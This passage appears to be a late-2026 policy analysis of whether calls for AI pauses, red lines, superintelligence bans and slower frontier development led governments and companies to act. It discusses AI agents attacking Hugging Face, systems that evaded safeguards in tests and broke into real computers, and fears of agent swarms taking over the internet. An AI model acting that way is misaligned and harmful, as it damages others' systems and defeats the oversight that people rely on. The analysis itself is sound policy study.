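The letter had more effect on politicians. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist passages but accepted its core message, and they promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT had already forced the Parliament to think about. Those rules have applied since August 2025. None of the later calls has come this close to a binding result. In July 2023, seven companies also made a voluntary commitment to the White House to have outside experts help test their models before release.

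In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, but the signatories also wanted time to build institutions, which take years to set up regardless of what the models can do. By June 2026, Amodei worried that governments were at least a year behind.

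### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and over 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no AI system should ever do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. They chose an early date because they expected AI to become harder for humans to control within a few years. They gave governments fifteen months and asked for a political agreement, which is usually quicker to reach than a treaty.

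With less than a month left, governments had produced only statements. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). On September 21, almost a year after the launch, 22 political leaders signed a call for control of the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they asked UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. The leaders did not specify the thresholds. The leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia signed, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not.

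On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This in effect set a new deadline, almost eleven months after the one for red lines, and for a weaker measure. Many of the countries at the summit also had other priorities. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's formal call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

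Guterres had also wanted countries to start negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. On November 21, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, and one critic noted that the talks were in their fourteenth year. Activists say armies have already used such weapons, so a lack of visible danger does not explain the delay. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, and his successor will have to press for both agreements.

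### Calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, but they set no date. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot in a TIME essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). In November, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left, as Common Dreams reported.

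No government had banned superintelligence by early December. The nearest thing to a response in the United States was the Sanders and Casar bill, which would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Miotti's essay probably did not inspire the bill, since both appeared in the same month.

Hinton's year would end around November 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress could not wait even until 2027. The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 do not take their seats until January 2027, so she was in effect appealing to the outgoing Congress. Its Republican leaders had concentrated on supporting innovation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

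In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. The group's director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze in 1983. No freeze followed, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles.

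### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Anthropic weakened that promise in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits the racing game, where no player gains by holding back alone. It is also evidence against relying on promises made years in advance, since Anthropic loosened this one as its models were becoming more dangerous.

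In June, Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to impose limits instead. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He thought another year or two of progress would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. He wanted independent testers to check the largest models for four dangers:

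- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government would be able to block a model that failed. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and he feared early rules would miss them. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity.

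These proposals went further than an executive order President Trump had already issued, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress did not act on them that summer. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of legislation before the November elections was essentially gone.

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the same phrase in September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan began with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company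 with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate limits on AI progress, and then democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Embedded evaluators were the quickest result of any of these calls. Anthropic committed to them at once and OpenAI followed, but the commitment has proved weaker than it sounded. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies let evaluators in but do not give them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. METR had also begun investigating Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay, so the essay extended an existing practice.

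On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. But Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain the extra year he hoped for.

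Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to research the abilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company needs four months to build each model with the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. If better AI then cut the building time to one month, the cycle would take about four months with a 90-day wait, but only about six weeks with a 14-day wait. The longer wait would therefore prevent a runaway but still let progress speed up a great deal, especially if researchers kept using older models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected similarly in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), calling the proposed waiting periods "too fast".

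Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains how he would find that out.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. AP describes its main measures as internal and external safety audits. Trump called this approach "self-policing". In October he formed a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the 120 days began on October 16, when her article was published, they end in mid-February 2027.

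On December 3, the companies accepted more deadlines, agreeing to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can meet these deadlines without slowing development, which is probably why they were easier to accept than a six-month pause. That also limits what the deadlines can achieve if the main danger is the speed of development.

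Trump opposed slowing down throughout. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord. AP later reported that he regards the industry as critical to global competition and to the American stock market. However, his administration does intervene in some model releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a law requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

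On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards the global coordination he had proposed. It commits the two governments to exchange information but doesn't require either to slow AI development.

### State laws and bills in Congress

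The binding American rules come from the states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, and Illinois followed in 2026. Mondaq reported in April that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators in California and New York were working on these laws before most of the calls described here, so the laws are better examples of preparing early than of responding to a deadline.

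The prospects for AI legislation in Congress improved after the elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. By December 4, three serious bills on frontier AI were under discussion, one of them still a draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

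| Bill | Who tests models | Control over release | Control over AI that builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside companies | models must meet federal standards | regulator can limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | developers need approval before release | no direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards | disclosure and audits |

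Much of what Amodei asked for in June and September is in the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its weakness is its long lead time. The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues write that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about eight months after Hinton's year ends and at least ten months after the period in which Amodei feared an internet takeover. For someone who accepts Hinton's and Amodei's dates, the emergency orders are the most valuable part of the bill.

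Trump could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

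A binding federal rule on chip exports may come sooner. The leaders of both parties in the House support using the annual defence bill to tighten limits on chip sales to China, and Amodei has asked for such limits. But a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales and a suspected Chinese agent, unrelated to any deadline for AI safety, increased support for them.

### Incidents or deadlines

The table sorts the results that came closest to each request, whatever caused them.

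| Request | Binding rules | Voluntary commitments | Statements and unpassed bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | EU rules for general-purpose AI, which do not require a pause | testing before release | replies from politicians |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | none | none | 22 leaders' call, Guterres's new date |
| Ban on superintelligence, 2025–26 | none | none | Sanders and Casar bill |
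| Mandatory testing and power to block models, June 2026 | none | auditors under the White House accord | three bills in Congress |
| Slower development, July to November 2026 | none | embedded evaluators, Anthropic's delay | limits in the SAFE AI Act |

The timing suggests that the agent incidents did more than the deadlines to make governments act. The red lines campaign had spent ten months asking for an agreement when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Within three months of the attack, 22 leaders issued their call, Trump signed the accord and formed his task force, and the United States and China agreed to share information about incidents.

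The content of the responses also supports this. The 22 leaders mentioned systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computers. The companies promised the White House that they would add controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as the agents had done. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the attack and the faster progress of AI since the summer.

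However, the leaders also cited warnings from scientists and executives, and some of the responses would probably have come anyway. World leaders gather at the UN every September, so a burst of international statements that month is normal. American politicians were also preparing for an election. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

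The political scientist John Kingdon's work offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that governments change policy when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together, which he called a policy window. On this account, the attack made the problem hard to ignore, while essays and letters supplied proposals, such as embedded evaluators, that officials could adopt quickly. A call that fails at first may therefore still be useful after an accident. Kingdon's theory fits the events of 2026 well, but it would also fit many other histories.

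No one can tell from the public record what would have happened if the same incidents had occurred without earlier warnings. Interviews with the officials who drafted the accord or the bills might help, especially interviews about what they were working on before July. By early December, nearly five months after the attack, neither deadlines nor incidents had produced a binding US federal limit on AI development.

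### What happens when a date passes

There is little direct evidence that missed deadlines have damaged anyone's credibility. The six-month pause is the only one of these requests whose period has clearly ended, and its signatories had not predicted a disaster within six months. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement drew more than 100,000 signatures, compared with about 33,000 for its 2023 letter, so the institute could still recruit supporters after its first campaign failed. This is weak evidence of trust, because signing an online statement takes a minute and many more people were worried about AI by 2025.

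Public criticism has focused on the motives of those giving the warnings. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company led the race and prepared to sell shares. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. Common Dreams quotes him as saying the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggested writing a strong bill and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. The SAFE AI Act is close enough to Amodei's proposals to serve as that test.

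People risk their credibility more by making predictions than by making requests. By September 2027, testers should be able to say whether Amodei was right to fear that swarms of AI agents could take over large parts of the internet. Hinton's warning will be much harder to assess. If Congress has still done nothing by November 2027 and life seems normal, sceptics will say that he was wrong, but he could reply that it is already too late.
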